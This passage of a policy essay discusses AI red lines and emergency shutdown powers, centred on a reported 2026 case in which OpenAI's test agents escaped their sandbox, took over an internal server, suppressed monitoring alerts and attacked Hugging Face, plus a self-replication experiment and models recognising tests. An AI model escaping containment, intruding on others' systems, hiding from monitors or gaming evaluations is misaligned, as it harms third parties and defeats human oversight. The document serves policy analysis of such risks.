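The replication line is the most precise, because a computer either contains a copy of a model or it doesn't. The power-seeking line depends almost entirely on the word "unduly", because an agent that runs an online shop has to gain money and customers to do its job, and an agent trying to escape would also seek money. The deception line describes a real danger clearly, but the better a system is at deceiving its testers, the less likely they are to find out that it has crossed the line.

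The scientists tried to get around this by putting the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A regulator could then refuse any model whose developer had failed to rule out deception, without having to show that the model was deceptive.

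This is probably the strongest idea in the statement, but it is very demanding. OpenAI calls even full safety cases an aspiration, and nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a frontier model won't deceive people. A regulator that applied the standard strictly might have to stop every frontier developer. If it accepted good test results instead, models might pass because they recognised that they were being tested.

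The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines was a political campaign that left governments to decide what the red lines should be. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly that September, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They asked for an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the letter named no specific lines. That made it easier to sign, but governments would have had to agree on the lines, the hardest part of the negotiation, in about 15 months.

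Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 24 September 2026, two of the campaign's organisers joined other groups in asking governments to "open negotiations". Their statement, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), concentrates on one red line. The groups want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, using a common, independently verified threshold. Campaigners in California have proposed their own limit.

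In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On 1 December Charter97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), citing Politico, reported that ministers from EU countries had proposed a global agreement to control AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but neither government has announced that red lines will be on the agenda.

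### Suppose governments banned autonomous replication

Replication looks like the easiest of the IDAIS red lines to turn into law, so it is a good test of the whole approach. Suppose governments agreed that no developer may allow an AI system to copy its weights onto computers the developer has not approved.

An agent that starts ten more agents on its developer's own servers clearly hasn't broken the rule, since agents now do this routinely to divide up work. Sending its weights to a rented server without permission clearly would break it. It shouldn't matter whether the copy ever runs, because stopping it may be much harder once it does.

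A ban on replication would not have covered the July attack, the best-known loss of control so far. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems while their weights stayed at OpenAI. Governments could also ban unauthorised hacking by AI agents, but they would then need to decide what to do about an agent that merely guesses a password.

A harder case would be an agent that uses an outside server to train a new model that behaves much as it does, without copying any weights. The IDAIS scientists covered this by including new systems of similar or greater ability, but a regulator would have to test both models to know whether the new one qualified. Models with publicly available weights are an even bigger problem because anyone can download them. Their developers can't approve each computer, so the rule would have to bind whoever runs the model.

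It also matters whether the rule forbids the act or the ability. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models could each create a separate running copy of themselves. They gave the models software for operating a computer and told them to replicate. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%.

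A ban on the ability to replicate might already make those models illegal, while a ban only on replication without human approval would have allowed the experiment, because the researchers had asked for it. Banning the act rather than the ability is more practical, but regulators could usually step in only after a copy exists.

If anyone noticed a breach, the developer would be the first. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take nearly three hours to send at 100 megabytes a second. A company that watches its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing that, and it can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that store its weights. But it could still miss the transfer. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing on an internal software server.

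Outsiders would see less. A cloud company knows that a customer has rented expensive chips but may not know what is running on them. The EU's AI Office should get a report if the developer had signed the Code. California might not get one if nobody was hurt, and no international body would have to be told.

Even if everybody learned of the breach, fining the developer wouldn't delete the copy. The authority would need the power to make a cloud company switch off the machines running it, including those in another country. The US and Chinese governments could send such a request through their new channel, but nothing they have published obliges either one to act on it.

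### Are fixed lines a good idea?

Governments would set a fixed line before there was a valuable model that crossed it. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reasons to decide that the danger is acceptable, and it can rewrite its own threshold as the model approaches it. A fixed line that bound every developer would also remove much of the excuse of competition. Anthropic cited its rivals when it loosened its own promises.

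Some harms also leave no chance to learn from mistakes. Governments can usually let companies experiment and punish those that cause damage, but this doesn't work if copies of a dangerous model have spread too widely to be recovered.

Critics object that terms such as "control", "deception" and "undue power" are too vague to enforce. That is a fair criticism of most of what governments have signed so far, but the replication example shows that they could write narrower rules. However, a narrow rule misses dangerous behaviour that its drafters didn't foresee. Governments could partly address this by forbidding a few clear acts and requiring developers to report a much wider range of events, then using those reports to decide what else to forbid.

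Verification is a more serious difficulty. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that both they and independent auditors can verify. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring partly supports this. The groups behind the September statement want such auditors to set the scope of their own investigations and publish freely, which would remove the main limits on that review.

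But OpenAI had invited those researchers. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read the code of their most advanced models, which both regard as important to national security. Governments may have to start with red lines that each country enforces at home and verify only part of what the other does.

Rivalry is the hardest objection to answer. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent maintains that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Older agreements aren't encouraging either. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic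 nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Even so, rivals can agree on a limit when neither gains much by breaking it. Perry World House sees more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. Bessent made a similar point about the Shenzhen understanding, saying that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition.

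A ban on autonomous replication is in each country's own interest, because a model that copies itself without permission is as much of a problem for the country that built it as for anyone else. A limit on recursive self-improvement might prevent more harm, but a government that accepted it would give up faster progress in AI and would have to trust its rival to do the same.

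## Can any government stop or penalise a developer?

A government can sue a developer without first agreeing on a red line with anyone. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using a law against unfair business practices and a section of the state's Civil Code from 1872. A judge could penalise the company and order it to change how it works. But lawsuits are slow, and no California official currently has a clear power to make a developer switch off a model. The outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, wants to create that power. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a model, but it hasn't yet done so over the 2026 incidents.

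### What ordinary law can do

Legislators wrote computer-crime law for human hackers, so it is hard to apply to attacks by AI agents. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers, but an agent can't be a defendant, and no employee is known to have wanted the attack. Even the Act's provision on recklessly causing damage requires the intrusion itself to be intentional. A prosecutor would have a better case if staff restarted a test knowing that its agents would almost certainly attack somebody.

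Negligence law doesn't require intent, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI by arguing that the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. The alert of 27 June would help its case, because OpenAI's staff knew by then that agents were misusing a server and let the test continue. But any award could be small, because the known losses were some credentials, code and internal data, plus the cost of cleaning up, and American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. A developer could therefore owe its victim very little even if it came close to causing a disaster.

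European victims have a similar problem. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to get evidence from companies and prove their case. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when a large company's experiments go wrong.

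Consumer protection law is broader because it lets a government act against a company that misleads the public, even if no single victim has lost much. The Federal Trade Commission can do this nationally, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception, while state attorneys general often can.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, but the subpoena has produced a higher number. Bonta writes in the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company recently admitted to his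 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The two counts may use different definitions, so they don't prove that OpenAI hid 60 serious incidents. But nobody outside the company had a figure like this before the state demanded answers. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

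The case has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The second is public nuisance, which traditionally covers harms such as a factory fouling a town's water. Bonta says OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

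California counties used public nuisance law against the makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. That paint was already in people's homes, whereas Bonta is largely asking the court to deal with attacks that haven't happened yet.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also asking for civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law caps these at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty escapes, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

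The order to change practices probably matters more than the money. A court could require OpenAI to test its agents on isolated machines or let an outsider check its monitoring, and could punish the company for disobeying. Such an order would be a binding safeguard written by someone other than a developer, and it would apply even to models that OpenAI never sells.

#### How strong is the case?

One of Bonta's weaker accusations is that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while experimenting with them. Testers have to do this to find out the worst a model can do, and the British government's institute had switched off the filters in the tests that went wrong in July. A court that treated the practice as unlawful in itself might discourage useful testing.

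The stronger accusation is that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. This fits OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents first reached the internet in May. But Bonta also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas in OpenAI's published account, its staff made the connection themselves on 19 July, after finding stolen credentials, and then told Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers will probably point out this discrepancy, though neither version makes its monitoring look good.

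OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His complaint has some merit, since Anthropic and Google have reported escapes too. But it is a poor legal defence, because if every laboratory tests dangerous models in weak sandboxes, a court could conclude that the whole industry is careless.

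OpenAI's openness may also have hurt it, because Bonta built much of his case on incidents the company disclosed, including agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may respond by publishing less, which is a good reason for the law to require disclosure.

#### Is SB 53 part of it?

The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. One obvious reason to prefer the older laws is that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Another is that the state's emergency office had already said the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. An unfair competition claim also doesn't depend on anyone having been injured.

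SB 53 could still matter because California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the same conduct could violate both laws.

Boone reported that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Those cases are about what a chatbot tells its users, not about agents escaping control, but they may help settle how far state consumer law applies to an AI company.

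### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta had some influence over OpenAI's safety decisions before the attack. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had controlled the business, and attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to block the change.

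They used this leverage to obtain written terms on safety. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Officials used corporate and charity law to create a power to stop an AI model, which is unusual. But OpenAI's own committee holds that power, and an attorney general can't have a model halted just by asking the committee. The power to halt applies to releases, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee could have demanded better precautions for that model, but only if it had known there was a problem.

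### What California wants to add

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It brought forward the deadlines for the state's two new laws on auditors to May and December 2027, and gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Newsom asked them to consider placing independent verifiers inside the large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify the documents that SB 53 requires, and adding a range of loss-of-control events to the incidents that companies must report. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an outsider regularly checking that it works. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, noted that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown requirement, two years earlier.

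The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

Its biggest proposal is that the state should set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. Independent testers would check every developer against these standards during training, testing and use. In the Governor of California's summary, the baseline applies to all AI companies. That may be too broad, because a ten-person firm that builds a scheduling assistant doesn't need the same rules as OpenAI.

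According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the other recommendations include:

- reporting critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees
- licensing auditors, and perhaps having the state assign them to companies
- making developers of large models show that they can shut them down
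- giving officials the power to order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system
- making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and allowing the state to limit the practice.

Having the state assign auditors would address a weakness that auditors admit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

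The 48-hour rule would have made little difference after the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI announced its role about that quickly. For the Medicare breach, the deadline would have been 14 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. The rule would apply only if legislators also widened the definition of a reportable incident, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

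#### A cap on AI that builds AI

The most ambitious proposal is to cap recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a ban on it, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The governor's summary instead describes a power to cap it. Unlike a ban, which would apply from the start, this power would let the state wait for evidence that automated research was becoming dangerous.

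Either version needs a way to measure automated research. An agent that fixes a bug in training software is helping to build the next model, but few people would want to forbid that. An agent that chooses the training method, runs the experiments and decides which version to keep is much closer to what the panel fears. Officials can't distinguish the two by computing power alone, because a company could use a great deal of it on harmless testing. The proposed disclosure is still a sensible start, because it would help the state decide which developers to inspect, such as one whose spending on automated research had risen tenfold in six months.

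#### What needs a new law

Governor Newsom can speed up the agencies' work and Attorney General Bonta can sue, but almost everything else in the report needs legislation. Neither can rewrite SB 53's definition of an incident or create a licence for auditors. California's governor has broad powers during a declared emergency, including commandeering private property, but nobody has tested whether those powers extend to an AI model.

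The legislature can consider new bills from 7 December. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, urged Newsom to use his existing powers or call a special session, an idea he had raised himself in September. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He hasn't specifically promised to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 53 lost its audits and most of its maximum penalty in the legislature, so the shutdown power could be weakened too.

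A proposed California ballot measure, reviewed by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would create a more powerful regulator. This commission would certify AI companies' protection plans every year, including their plans against loss of human control. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding what their AI could do, and in limited circumstances it could delay the expansion. It could also issue emergency orders. Officials could then step in before a model became dangerous, but they would have to judge an ability the model didn't yet have.

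### The federal government

Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's plan, or at least to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). States can set stricter rules than a federal floor but not a federal ceiling, so a weak ceiling could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

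In June 2025 Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself, but a company facing a Californian shutdown order could expect some sympathy from the federal government.

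Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Citing Politico, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* that the government could block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as this didn't affect their independence.

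Anthropic's thresholds are almost the same as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and they have the same weakness. The July agents did far less than $1 billion of damage. An official could argue that the model behind them might do much worse next time, but the company would call that speculation. A power to block releases also wouldn't stop a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory, and neither would the deployment ban in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

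Anthropic's bill would give the federal government a legal power it now lacks to keep the most dangerous models off the market. Anthropic also deserves some credit for asking for rules that would bind it. But according to Tom's Hardware, the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. If that kept California from using a shutdown power of its own, the public would depend on one department in an administration that opposes slowing AI down. Kuang reported that Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

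The White House has shown that it can hold up a model by request, without a new law, as it did with GPT-5.6 and the models it kept from British testers. Such requests work quickly because companies want to stay on good terms with the government. But they are a poor substitute for a legal power, because the public doesn't know what evidence would prompt a request and the company has no formal way to appeal.

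### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia was in a harder position after the Medicare breach because the developer, OpenAI, was overseas. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, but the government depended on OpenAI for much of its information about it.

Australia also had no law written for frontier developers. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mostly on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute instead of mandatory rules for the riskiest AI. Australia's Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor would have to prove intent, as in the United States.

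Australia can still set conditions for any company that wants to do business there. It could require foreign developers to report promptly when their agents enter Australian systems, and stop government agencies from buying from those that don't. This wouldn't let Australian officials stop a test in California, but a warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the portal a month sooner.

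### How an emergency order might have worked in July

If California's proposals had been law in the summer of 2026, an emergency order could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if several things had gone right. OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. A 48-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests and four days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems.

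The state would need a trigger that officials could apply in hours. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) concentrates on events that could do billions of dollars of damage, comparable to the most severe level in China's plan for natural disasters. That threshold is reasonable for mobilising a whole country but much too high for pausing one company's test. A better trigger would require both that agents had taken over a system meant to contain them or entered somebody else's computers, and that the developer couldn't show it had stopped them. OpenAI's agents had met the first condition by 5 July. OpenAI replaced the server, but the agents were back on the internet three days later, so it could hardly have shown that it had stopped them.

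5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, but the Office of Emergency Services has staff on duty around the clock. They are used to fires and earthquakes, so they would need an AI expert on call, ideally one who already knew the company's systems from an audit. The expert could advise, and a senior official would sign the order. Under the panel's proposal, the state would step in only if the company refused to act. In this case officials would probably have called OpenAI first, and the company might well have agreed to keep the tests off.

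An order to "shut down the model" is too broad. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already paying for, so switching it off everywhere would have interrupted the work of people who had nothing to do with the test. Officials could instead have ordered OpenAI to stop the hacking tests, cut the agents' internet access and preserve the logs. They should also forbid the company to delete the weights, because investigators may need them to find out what went wrong.

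A developer may keep the same model in several data centres, some of them outside California. The order should therefore name the company and cover every copy it controls, wherever the machines are. It couldn't recall copies that an agent had sent elsewhere or that the public had downloaded, so the power is most useful before any copy has left the company's control.

A developer should have to obey an order before challenging it, but the wait should be short. American law has allowed this approach to other dangers for more than a century. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize rotten poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue later if they had been wrong. An order against an AI developer could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The judge would need to see confidential technical evidence, and the state would have to show why a narrower order wouldn't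 work.

California could already ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can grant very quickly when someone faces irreparable harm. The proposed power would save some time, but the reporting rule that goes with it would help more, because in early July nobody in the state government knew there was a reason to seek an order.

### Objections to a shutdown power

Companies need to know what could trigger an order. If the law refers only to a "dangerous" model in an "emergency", officials might disagree about whether a strange transcript is enough or whether they should wait for something as serious as a power cut. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing specific events, as in the July example. The list would miss some dangers, so a court should be able to authorise an order in a case that isn't on it.

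An official could also abuse the power. A governor might threaten to shut down a company that had criticised them, or go easy on one that employed thousands of voters. A short time limit, a quick hearing and a duty to publish the reasons once it was safe would reduce this risk but not remove it. But officials can already put pressure on developers in private, as the White House has done, and that is harder to challenge than a public order that a judge must review.

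How much an order harms competitiveness depends on how long it lasts and how much it covers. A three-day order against one set of tests would have disrupted OpenAI much less than the training pause it chose for itself after the July attack. A long cap on automated research would do more harm, because it would slow Californian companies while competitors in China and elsewhere carried on. The state has a better case for emergency stops than for a permanent cap that it imposes alone.

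A developer might also move its riskiest work out of California. The state could respond by applying the duties to any company that sells its models in California, wherever it does its research, but a court might find that this regulates too much activity outside the state. Congress could avoid that problem with a national law, which is a good reason for Newsom to want one and for the states to care whether it would let them set stricter rules of their own.
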